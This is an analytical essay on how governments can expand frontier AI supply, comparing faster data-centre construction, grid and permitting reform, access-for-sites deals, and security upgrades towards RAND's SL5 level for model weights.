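# Data-Centre Security and Energy Policy as Ways to Expand the Supply of Frontier AI, and Why They Work Slowly

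## What frontier AI supply consists of and how a data centre gets built

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. They run in data centres, which are groups of buildings filled with specialised chips and the electrical and cooling equipment the chips need. Frontier AI supply is the amount of use of these models that developers are able and willing to provide at a given time. Governments that want more of it can speed up construction, secure more electricity, or help operators make more sites secure enough to hold the strongest models. These measures usually take years, whereas companies can lease chips from one another, move them between purposes or ration customers' use within weeks. This difference in speed comes from what supply consists of and the work of building a new site.

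### The components of supply

Frontier compute consists of advanced chips that are powered, running and able to train or serve the most capable models. Chips in storage don't count towards supply because they need a building, cooling and steady electricity to run. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates computing capacity from public evidence, covered 99 large AI data centres with room for 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of computing equipment. Including cooling and other overheads, the sites could draw 20.4 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Their average draw is typically 60–80% of capacity because machines are sometimes idle or under maintenance.

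Supply also depends on efficiency, or how much use each unit of raw computing power can support. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimated that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Developers use AI chips to train models, to run research experiments, and for inference, which means running a finished model to serve customers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development, and that research had a larger share the year before. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the training runs that produce released models took about 10% of the $5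 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The shares of actual calculation may differ from these shares of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Still, a developer short of capacity for its customers could postpone many experiments, though its later models would suffer somewhat.

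### Addition and reallocation

Suppose the world has one million suitable chips running. One developer rents 400,000 of them and uses half for research and training and half to serve customers. If it moves 50,000 chips from research to customers, its capacity to serve customers rises by 25%, its research capacity falls by 25%, and the world still has one million chips running. If it then leases 100,000 chips from a company that was using them for something else, its fleet grows to 500,000, but the world total stays the same. Both steps are reallocation. Addition happens when somebody switches on chips that were not running before, as when a new site with 100,000 chips raises the total to 1.1 million.

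Frontier AI supply can thus grow while frontier compute stays the same. It has room to grow because the leading developers use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of operational capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, so a new contract can give them more chips without any construction.

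Real deals often mix the two. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI under the name SpaceXAI, rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic was due to start using SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis in June 2026, the same month the site's computing capacity doubled, so some of the capacity Anthropic gained may have been new rather than reallocated. Contracts also limit reallocation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that a developer may not control the chips on which a cloud partner serves its models, in which case it cannot switch them to research.

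### Converting gigawatts into chips and dollars

Companies usually give a data centre's size in terms of power when they announce it, and this can be roughly converted into a number of chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites a SpaceX stock-market filing that describes the site's first cluster as about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors on 210 megawatts (MW). That is 1.9 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. At roughly 2 kW per chip, one gigawatt (a million kilowatts) runs about 500,000 chips.

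The gigawatt in that sum is server power, but figures in announcements often refer to a broader measure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts IT power, which covers all the computing equipment, at about 1.14 times server power. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. By default, Epoch takes it to be 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others. A site with one gigawatt of facility power therefore runs only about 310,000 to 370,000 chips of this kind.

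The amount of computing a megawatt supports also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* records that Amazon ran nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, on 398 MW of IT power, or 0.8 kW each, but those chips were weaker. When Epoch converts each site's chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an older standard chip, the first Colossus 2 cluster delivered about 50% more computing per megawatt than New Carlisle.

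Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. IT hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and land, buildings, labour, and mechanical and electrical equipment account for the other $14 billion. Spread over 500,000 chips, the total is $88,000 per chip. Epoch's December 2026 documentation gives a lower figure, $38 billion, but per gigawatt of IT power. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, so the newer figure looks like the same estimate in a different unit rather than a sign of falling prices.

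### The stages of a project

A developer or its contractor first chooses a site, mainly for its access to power. Distance from users matters little. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a long answer. Companies have favoured places such as Texas, where natural gas is plentiful and regulation is lighter.

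At the next stage, local authorities typically require building, water and air-quality permits. Nearly every large site needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute. Gas turbines also need one.

The power agreement is a contract with the local utility. Drawing power under it requires interconnection, which is the study, approval and construction needed to join a large consumer or a power plant to the grid. A data centre of this size counts as a large load, a single customer big enough to need its own grid study. The utility may offer firm service, which promises power at all times, or non-firm service, which it can cut under set conditions. A company can also use behind-the-meter power, which is generated and used on site without passing through the public grid. On-site power used only until the grid connection is ready is called bridge power.

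*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) estimates that building the shell takes 18–24 months in most American markets. Time to power, which it measures from the developer's first interconnection request to the date the utility can deliver the contracted megawatts, averages four years. Large transformers alone take two to four years to arrive from most manufacturers, so an owner who waits until the roof is on to order them may end up with a finished building that cannot operate.

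Once the shell is built, contractors install power distribution equipment, cooling pipes and network cables. The chips arrive in racks, which are cabinets that hold dozens of processors each. The data centre can begin operating when one building or hall has power, cooling and working chips, and it reaches full capacity when every building on the campus has them.

Many of these steps can overlap. The utility can build its line and substation while the shell goes up, and the owner can order transformers, switchgear and chips long before the rooms for them are built. Separate buildings on one campus can be at different stages. But contractors cannot lawfully build without permits, and they cannot fit out a hall until it has a roof. No rack can run before its power and cooling work. Lovely also advises contractors to confirm a signed power commitment, with a delivery date, before they start detailed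 design. Some owners push to move faster without one and accept the risk.

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, part of its Stargate programme, shows the sequence at full scale. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, contractors began clearing land at the end of May 2024. Oracle, which owns the chips, started delivering racks in June 2025, before the interior work was due to finish in September. The first building, with 103 MW of IT power and about 50,000 chips, was running by late September, 16 months after land clearing began. The first two buildings did not have to wait for the campus's larger substation, because a smaller one from 2022, enlarged in 2024, could already supply them. Six of the eight buildings were in use by September 2026, and Epoch estimates that the last two followed around 1 November, 29 months after the start.

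Work on Colossus 2 went faster. Land clearing began in February 2025 beside an existing building, and the first cluster was online in October. The company installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch thinks it may have done to get approval faster.

### How Epoch AI measures construction time

Few companies publish their progress in detail, so Epoch reconstructs it from satellite images, permits and company statements. The images show land clearing, roofs and cooling equipment. AI data centres give off so much heat that the chillers usually stand outside or on the roof. Analysts can count the units and their fans there, then estimate how much computing the equipment could cool. Air-quality permits list the backup generators, which also help indicate the site's size.

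For each site, Epoch AI dates the start of construction, the start of operation, and the point when facility power reaches one gigawatt. If it has no direct evidence that a building is operating, it assumes operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if power or cooling equipment is still missing. In November 2025 it reported that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt. Much of that range was forecast, since no site had yet reached a gigawatt.

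A year later, we can check this against the site records. The dates below for reaching a gigawatt are based on Epoch's later estimates of IT power, multiplied by its allowance for cooling and other overheads.

| Site | Land clearing | First operation | 1 GW forecast (Nov 2025) | 1 GW reached | Time from land clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Feb 2026 | June 2026 | about 16 months |
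| New Carlisle | Feb 2024 | June 2025 | Jan 2026 | March 2026 | about 25 months |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | Sept 2025 | July 2026 | Nov 2026 | 29 months |

All three reached a gigawatt two to four months later than forecast. Epoch had expected two more sites, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fayetteville, to do so by May 2026. At the end of November, Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power and Microsoft's largest site had 636 MW, so both were short of a gigawatt even with the larger allowance. The one-year figure at the bottom of the range was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which took a third longer. The gigawatt sites finished so far have taken about 16 to 29 months.

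These milestones are counted from when the ground is cleared. They leave out the site search, the permits and any part of the power agreement that came earlier, so the full lead time from the decision to build to the first usable capacity is longer.

The estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and that its database covers 46% of the world's running AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, dated 17 April 2026, listed 0.6 GW as already operating at Abilene. Five days later Oracle announced 200 MW, and Epoch now dates the third and fourth buildings to late May, although they had looked complete from above in March. Chip types are even harder to determine. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the computing estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu,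 China, by almost half while barely changing the power estimate. Companies also define "operational" differently, with some counting from the first electrical load and others from the first working cluster. A difference of a few months between two sites is therefore weak evidence that one builder was faster, though errors of this size would not make a two-year project look like a six-month one.

### Security levels

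A site also has to be secure enough for the model it hosts. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without its developer. If a developer or a government requires a certain level of security for the strongest models, only chips at sites that meet it count towards the supply of those models.

The usual yardstick comes from RAND, an American research organisation, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

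- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts with modest resources.
- **SL3:** organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- **SL4:** standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations.
- **SL5:** operations to which the most capable of those states give top priority.

Large campuses are hard to secure to the upper levels, even before any chips arrive. About 3,000 people from several organisations were working on the Abilene site in July 2025, and vetting them all is difficult. The operator also cannot easily hide the site, because any government with a satellite can see the chillers that Epoch used to estimate its capacity.

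## The case for building faster

One answer to a shortage of frontier AI is to build more data centres sooner. Supporters want governments to remove the delays to new sites, mainly in permitting and grid connection. Some support this because they worry about who will get to use the best models, and others because they worry about which countries will host the chips.

### Why access could become scarce

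Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the case from the users' side in *Cut Off* (2026). He expects access to the newest models to become scarce for most of the world, partly because developers won't have enough chips to serve everyone. He contrasts AI with ordinary software, where Microsoft gains from every new market because an extra licence costs it almost nothing to supply. Each additional user of a frontier model takes up chip time that another customer, or the developer's own researchers, could have used. A country that offers only a large market therefore can't count on being served. Leicht takes Anthropic's deal to rent capacity from its rival xAI as a sign of how scarce chips had become by May 2026.

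Leicht accepts the common objection that AI keeps getting cheaper, but only for a given level of capability. Next year's users may get the abilities of Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model that spring, at a low price. But he expects Mythos's successor to cost more to run than Mythos did, as new frontier models generally have. The cheaper old model doesn't help a company whose competitors have the new one, or a bank whose attackers do. The strength of this argument depends on how many users face such competitors or attackers. In an earlier essay, *Import Imperatives*, Leicht grants that not every use will need the very best AI, but thinks the odds of needing it are high enough that no responsible government should go without it.

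Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, reaches a similar conclusion from the growth in demand, which she estimates at about fivefold a year since 2020, well above the gains in efficiency. She lists energy permits and transmission lines among the most important things governments can change. Her list also includes advanced chip packaging and memory, which building permits cannot speed up.

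Leicht proposes building many data centres. He writes that every processor that comes online this year makes a fairer spread of access more likely in three years. The three-year figure is a rough judgement. A chip can serve customers on the day it starts, so he presumably means that capacity must build up for years before it changes who gets access.

More chips would also solve only part of the problem Leicht describes. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave the model to only a few companies because attackers might misuse it. Leicht expects such security limits to continue, and he expects the US government to use its control over access as leverage in other disputes.

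### Trading sites for access

Leicht also wants American allies to use their land and electricity to bargain for access to frontier models. A country would offer an American cloud company or AI developer a site with energy, perhaps at a subsidised price, in return for a contract that guarantees access. If the company broke the contract, the host could cut the power and leave the company's investment idle. If Washington tried to restrict access, companies with billions of dollars in foreign sites would have a reason to lobby against it. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes the same exchange and adds that the data centres should be secure.

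In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI, Leicht said a host country should ask for parity with the American commercial market, so that a model on sale to American companies is also on sale to its own. He would rather see countries sign with developers than with the US government, which had brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain. He thinks developers would accept if the host country could deliver something like a gigawatt of power in one to two years. When he spoke, no existing deal guaranteed parity.

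A guarantee of access needs more than one clause, because a supplier can fail its customer in several ways. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* proposes a remedy for each. If the supplier raises its prices, the customer needs to be able to switch to another supplier. If the supplier runs short of chips and cuts the quantity, the customer needs several suppliers running their models in different places, and perhaps some chips at home, because nobody can stockpile AI use as they can oil. To prepare for a complete cut-off, Leicht recommends secure domestic sites for national-security work and a weaker model from a dependable ally.

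Leicht had earlier criticised national building programmes in *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), complaining that most governments were planning sites equivalent to 100,000 to 500,000 H100 chips without knowing what they wanted them for. He estimated that the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" and France's projects together would hold perhaps 2% of the world's computing capacity in early 2027. An access deal gives such sites a purpose but doesn't make them larger, so the host's leverage depends on finding a developer that badly needs the capacity.

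An episode in June 2026 showed how such a guarantee could fail. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts that a US export-control directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Leicht, speaking to 80,000 Hours during the suspension, called the case a red herring, arguing that parity was intact because no market had Fable 5. But the order targeted foreign nationals, and parity survived only because Anthropic could not identify them. With better identity checks, American users could have kept the models while allied countries lost them, whatever their contracts promised. Leicht's better argument is that companies with sites abroad could persuade Washington to exempt trusted allies, though nobody has yet tried this.

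### What a delay costs the owner

Leicht's bargain works only if the host can build quickly enough to interest a developer. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates how much speed is worth to the company that owns the site.

Their financial model follows a hypothetical 100 MW data centre with Nvidia GB200 chips, built on undeveloped land and owned by a large cloud company that pays for it out of its own cash. They calculate what the site would be worth in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country they estimate the cost of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes, and when the first chips would start running. The site reaches full capacity a year later. They average the results of two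 cases, one in which the owner runs gas turbines until the grid connection is ready and one in which it waits for the grid.

For income, the paper assumes that an hour on one chip initially sells for $10 in every country and that the owner sells 70% of the hours. The price then falls as newer chips appear. The owner replaces the chips every four years, and each new set earns about as much as the last. The paper adds up the cash flows over 12 years of operation, plus a final value for the business of eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It discounts future money at about 6% a year after inflation. This values the American site at roughly $10 billion, and the table shows how much of that value various setbacks would remove.

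| Change at the US site | Loss of lifetime value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 3-month delay | 178 |
| 6-month delay | 353 |
| 12-month delay | 543 |
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Electricity price rises by half | 221 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | 172 |
| Hot climate raises cooling needs | 60 |

The American site spends less than 5% of its yearly revenue on electricity, so the price of electricity matters less than people often assume. Cheap land and labour matter little too, because most of the capital cost is computing equipment, which sells for similar prices everywhere.

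At full capacity the site initially earns nearly $200 million a month, or more than $2 billion a year, yet a year's delay costs only $543 million. The loss is smaller than a year's income because the owner also buys its chips a year later, and the site still runs for 12 years. At a discount rate of 6%, a project worth $10 billion today is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or $9.43 billion, if everything happens a year later. That loss of about $570 million is close to the model's figure, so discounting accounts for nearly all of the result.

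The same calculation gives losses of about $145 million for a three-month delay, $290 million for six months and $840 million for 18. The model's figures for these delays are somewhat higher, and they rise unevenly because it counts cash flows in whole years. A delay that pushes the chip purchase into the next year makes the site look better, so in the model a one-year delay costs much less than double a six-month one.

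An owner that has already bought its chips would lose more. At Epoch AI's typical prices, 100 MW of servers hold about $3 billion of computing equipment. Leaving that equipment without power for a year would tie up the money at a cost of about $180 million, at the same 6%, and the chips could lose a quarter of their four-year working life. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that chips could sit waiting for power more often as companies commit to deliveries further in advance. They also think a developer with earlier access to chips gains a lasting lead by training better models and winning customers, but the $543 million doesn't include the value of that lead.

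Even so, their claim that "time swamps every other factor" is too strong for their own figures. A six-month delay costs about as much as losing state tax incentives, and less than a doubling of the electricity price. India has announced a 20-year tax holiday that could save an eligible site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as opening a year sooner. They object to the tax holiday because of its cost to the Indian treasury. Revenue matters more than any of these factors. A 5% increase would raise the site's value by 8.5%, whereas a year's delay would lower it by 5.5%.

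### How long each country takes

Phillips-Robins and colleagues measure time to power from project approval, when the owner has its main permits and a confirmed source of electricity, until the first chips are running. They estimate 22 months for the UAE, 24 for the United States, 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. Their estimates for most of the other countries are between two and three years.

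The American figure is much shorter than Lovely's four-year average, mainly because it starts later and stops at the first chips rather than at full contracted power. It averages 30 months for a site that waits for the grid with 18 months for one that uses gas turbines first. Each estimate is five months longer than the matching average in Epoch AI's data on 20 American projects (25 and 13 months), because grid queues are growing and Epoch may have picked unusually fast projects. Evidence from other countries is thinner. For example, the estimate of 39 months for a grid-connected site in India rests mainly on two projects by one company, Colt.

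These timelines are a problem for access deals. Leicht's benchmark for a big data centre is 18 to 24 months. Of the countries that might offer such a deal, the UAE meets the benchmark, but Britain, South Korea and Germany exceed it by at least ten months. A gigawatt site would probably take longer than the 100 MW one in the model. A government could still meet the benchmark at a few prepared sites. France, for example, has chosen four near power stations and promises them almost immediate grid connections.

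The countries' returns are so close that small changes in building speed alter their ranking. The UAE ranks first, with returns 3.5% higher than those of the United States, which ranks second. If American projects sped up by nine months, the United States would take the lead. If they slowed by a year, it would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. India would rise from fifth to second by building a year faster. The UAE would fall to fourth if its projects were delayed by a year and a half, a scenario considered in case the war in Iran drags on.

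The ranking also depends on the assumption that a chip earns the same everywhere. In a check against the prices Google and Amazon charged in January 2026 for an older generation of Nvidia chips, most countries fell within a 10% band, but South Korean prices were 23% higher. If each 1% of extra revenue adds 1.7% to a site's value, as in the model, a premium of that size would add nearly 40%. South Korea's 16-month disadvantage against the United States lowers a site's value by only about 7.5%. The premium may not last, and it applies to renting chips for inference rather than training. But if even part of it lasted, South Korea would have some of the best returns of the ten, despite being one of the slowest places to build.

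The American estimate assumes a state that welcomes data centres, such as Texas. That assumption has weakened since June. Stratechery's *The End of Jensen* (2026) reports that Governor Greg Abbott declared a moratorium on new data-centre permits in September, and that his successor, Hinojosa, has pledged one on construction. Texas accounts for more than a quarter of the American capacity planned by 2030. Projects that already have permits may go ahead, but later ones may have to move to slower states.

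### From owners' returns to public access

Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to subsidise electricity or cut taxes for data centres, since a site that gets its power will be profitable without help. They would rather shorten the wait:

- **Queues:** Grid operators should charge fees and set milestones, so that speculative requests drop out. Industry insiders report that two-thirds of data-centre requests vanish when developers have to pay.
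- **Fast lanes:** Governments should review some projects first, such as those that use clean energy, pay for grid upgrades or accept cuts in supply when the grid is under stress.
- **Connection rules:** Grid operators should let power plants connect before all the upgrades are complete, and reduce their output when lines are full. The Texas grid connects projects this way in two to three years, against five to seven elsewhere in the United States.
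- **Equipment:** Governments should support makers of transformers and turbines, but only where a lack of investment is what holds production back.
- **Bridge power:** Sites should get quick permits for cleaner temporary generation, such as solar panels with batteries.

The model supports some of these measures better than others. Its timelines include the wait for a grid connection, so they show the effect of a shorter queue. They leave out site selection, early planning and land permits. These steps are hard to compare across countries, and specialist firms often complete them before a cloud company buys the site. The model therefore can't show how much time a faster land permit would save. One industry operator said getting energy was the greater obstacle.

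Another limit is that a 100 MW site, though large enough to serve many customers, is too small to train a frontier model. The paper argues that the finances of a gigawatt site would look similar, because most costs rise in line with the number of chips. But a gigawatt site may take longer to build, since the paper also says that on-site gas power works well for hundreds of megawatts and becomes difficult at gigawatts.

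The largest gap is between the owner's profit and the public's access. In the model, a site earns the same income whether the developer serves customers or uses all the chips for its own research. High rental prices also raise the site's value, and those prices are high partly because chips are scarce. A year's delay leaves would-be users without the output of tens of thousands of chips for that year, and a 5.5% discount doesn't measure that loss. An extra year of service more than a decade later does little to make up for it.

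The authors want democracies to keep their lead over authoritarian states, not to increase the world total as such. "The need is not for an overall acceleration in the AI buildout", they write. Moving a project from the Gulf to Canada would serve their aim without adding any chips. They propose that allied governments speed up their reviews of one another's investments and perhaps give coalition members better access to advanced chips. If all these countries cut their delays, supply would probably still grow sooner, unless chips ran short.

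### Special compute zones

The main American proposal is for far larger sites. In early 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, called for "special compute zones", where the federal government would help companies quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 GW. That was about 50 times the size of the largest clusters at the time. The sites that reached 1 GW in 2026 would still have to grow about fivefold to reach 5 GW.

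IFP's plan would start with federal agencies listing suitable public sites, coal plants that are retiring and already have grid connections, and areas with good geothermal resources. Developers could then skip much of the search for a site and reuse existing power lines. Ben Della Rocca, who led the White House's work on AI infrastructure under President Biden, said in ChinaTalk's *Energy* (2025) that builders on federal land also avoid many state and local land-use permits. But projects on federal land are subject to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it.

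IFP would shorten that study with categorical exclusions, which exempt types of activity that normally do little harm. They can reduce a review from months or years to weeks. Other environmental laws, such as the Clean Water Act, still apply. IFP particularly wants exclusions for federal energy loans. The Department of Energy can't pay out a loan for a new reactor until the full review is complete, so the developer has to finance years of design work and early orders itself. With an exclusion for activities that disturb nothing on the ground, the department could release money in stages and the developer could order parts sooner.

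IFP proposes using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to get equipment faster. Title I of the act would let the government move orders for data-centre turbines, transformers and switchgear to the front of manufacturers' queues. This would help the zones but make every other customer wait longer, because it wouldn't increase the supply of equipment. Title III could increase supply, because it allows loans and purchase commitments that help manufacturers expand. IFP also suggests that Title III's wording, which lets the president act "without regard to the limitations of existing law", might allow the government to waive NEPA reviews or override local zoning. So far, though, projects under the act have gone through NEPA reviews.

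An "AI data center czar" would coordinate the agencies, so developers wouldn't have to settle land, loans and permits with each one separately. The last part of the plan, which wouldn't speed anything up, would require companies that receive federal help to protect their models against the most capable state hackers. The government would help them screen staff and test their defences.

Even with all this, new power plants would take years. IFP would rely on natural gas in the near term, but says an efficient gas plant takes at least three years to build. Its example of a cleaner zone would get 5 GW from geothermal energy by 2030. Three wells produce about 10 MW, so the zone would need 1,500. American oil and gas companies have drilled far more than that in a single region in five years, but nobody had yet shown that the new geothermal methods work at the scale of a large power station.

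*Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also recommended federal sites for 5 GW clusters, emergency permits for crowded areas such as Northern Virginia, and hubs that pair 2 GW of data centres with at least as much nuclear power. OpenAI, which stood to gain from faster building, helped fund that research. In Europe, the think tank CFG has designed smaller zones. Its *Special Compute Zones FAQ* describes pre-approved sites that start with at least 200 MW and a legal limit of 180 days for all permits. Its *Special Compute Zones submission* asks for an EU regulation that would require member states to create these zones.

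## The case for securing data centres first

A new data centre adds to the supply of frontier AI only if developers are able and willing to run their strongest models in it. People who put security first argue that a site shouldn't count if a foreign state could copy, alter or destroy those models there. Suppose a developer has 500,000 chips, but only 100,000 are at sites secure enough for its government to allow its newest model to run there. The other 400,000 can't serve that model. A new campus with 100,000 chips but too little security couldn't serve it either. The campus could take over older models and other less sensitive work from the secure sites, which would free chips for the newest model until those sites had no other work left to move.

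Developers now run their strongest models at sites that fall short of SL5, so weak security does little to limit supply. But after a serious theft, a new law could disqualify most chips in use at once, and secure replacements would take years to build. This risk is the main supply-related reason to start early.

### Theft, tampering and physical attack

Theft of a model's weights doesn't reduce supply, because the developer's chips keep running, but the developer and its government can no longer control who uses the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. The size of the weights helps defenders. They fill terabytes of storage, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation,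 as a researcher could with an idea, and a large transfer is hard to hide.

Tampering means changing a model, or the machines it runs on, so that it fails or misbehaves when the attacker chooses. The site may seem to work normally for months. Once the developer discovers the tampering, it may have to withdraw the model or repeat part of its training. Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can restart after a failure. An attacker can steal and run these copies, or corrupt them, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that existing security standards don't cover them well.

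A physical attack destroys chips, and that capacity is lost even if the developer has preserved the model by keeping its weights elsewhere. A cluster also stops if it loses power or cooling. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that the US government doesn't designate data centres as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them.

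A measure that reduces one of these risks can increase another. If a developer spreads a model over ten sites, a single strike destroys less of its capacity, but a thief has ten places to steal the weights from.

### Why companies may spend too little

Companies already want to keep their models from competitors, but Sella Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Institute for Progress, 2025) that they will still spend less on security than the public interest requires. Nevo co-wrote the RAND report that defined the five security levels.

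Companies have less incentive to spend on security because other people bear much of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, and saves it for a war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Competition also discourages spending, because a company that invests heavily in security on its own may fall behind rivals that don't.

Some invented numbers show how the two problems differ. Suppose protection costs a company $1 billion and prevents $3 billion of expected harm, of which $500 million would fall on the company. Society gains $2 billion from the protection, but the company loses $500 million. If $1.2 billion of the harm would fall on the company instead, it would gain $200 million, unless the extra work delayed its products and it lost $400 million in sales to a faster rival. If all its rivals had to meet the same requirement, it would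 keep those sales and have reason to support the rule. In the first case, the company would lose money even if its rivals were bound by the same rule, so it would have reason to resist, and a government would have to enforce the rule or pay for the protection itself.

Nevo's evidence comes from safety plans that companies had published by 2025. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which isn't meant to stop organised criminals or insiders. OpenAI's plan committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The companies' actual security may have been better than they promised, so the plans are only indirect evidence of underinvestment.

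IAPS also expects companies to underinvest in security, because a breach can harm national security and even a company's competitors. But it concedes that foreign hackers often break into high-security government systems too. Public money and control may therefore improve security without raising it to SL5.

### A national sprint towards SL5

Nevo writes that if American security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years from being able to do it. The essay proposes a two-to-three-year national programme led by the White House. It would cover software, hardware, staff and buildings, along with shared services such as quarterly mock attacks by government hackers.

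The programme's work on buildings would begin with a feasibility study of an SL5 data centre. Officials would check whether they could convert any existing government or commercial sites, and work out construction requirements, legal powers and a way to run the facility.

The government would then fund or build small pilot sites for inference. They wouldn't do pretraining, the long first stage of training that needs the largest clusters. Engineers would test security technology and train staff there, and government clients would use the sites for sensitive work. The sites could also house a model securely in an emergency, if its importance became clear only after training.

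If the pilots succeeded, the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would lead the construction of full-scale sites. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories, and only vetted people who needed to work there could enter. Nevo puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars. A gigawatt of ordinary servers already costs $44 billion at Epoch AI's typical prices, so it is unclear how much the security would add.

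The essay gives no separate dates for the three steps. The gigawatt sites finished in 2026 took about 16 to 29 months from land clearing, without a study or a pilot beforehand. A full-scale SL5 site would therefore be hard to finish within three years, and the pilots are more realistic in that time.

Nevo's aim is "optionality", which means developing the tools so that the country can raise security quickly if a model turns out to matter for national security. Nevo doesn't ask companies to adopt every protection at once. Companies or government agencies could then adopt the tools voluntarily, in return for payment, or because the law requires it. Nevo argues that this preparation doesn't in itself slow AI progress.

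This argument is more convincing for some measures than for others. A developer can install better software or start screening staff at a site that is already running. But IAPS warns that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some can't be added after construction. The owner must decide on those during design, and keeping the option open may mean paying for features that nobody ever uses.

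The pilot step looks more practical than it did in 2025. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 inference sites and concludes that proven technology is enough to build one today. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, joins them with one-way data links, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. Nobody has yet built a site to this design, and RAND still recommends detailed design work and prototypes.

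Such a site would also be awkward to use, because its outside connections would be limited, its software would stay fixed, and few people could enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The first SL5 chips would therefore do little for ordinary customers, who need online access and frequent updates.

### Recommendations from IAPS and the search for a standard

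IAPS drew on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It found that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand attacks by capable states. Chinese state hackers, for example, have entered important American networks and stayed there unnoticed for months or even years. No security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. IAPS makes four recommendations to Western governments and suggests how the United States could carry them out:

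- Develop a security standard in phases, beginning with current best practice and ending with protection against the most capable states. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the American version.
- Fund neglected research, such as work on chips that leak less information, on safer hardware supply chains and on keeping weights inside a site. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would create two posts for programme managers in hardware and supply-chain security.
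- Share information about breaches and near misses. OpenAI didn't tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023, because it believed the attacker had no link to a foreign government. A forthcoming federal rule could require such reports.
- Identify the key components that come from China and move their production to more trusted places. The Commerce Department would map the supply chains and discourage Chinese sourcing through import rules and conditions on chip exports.

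The fourth recommendation could conflict with faster construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that many critical parts for large transformers, which already take a long time to arrive, come from China. Excluding Chinese parts before new suppliers exist would lengthen the wait, although those suppliers might eventually reduce it.

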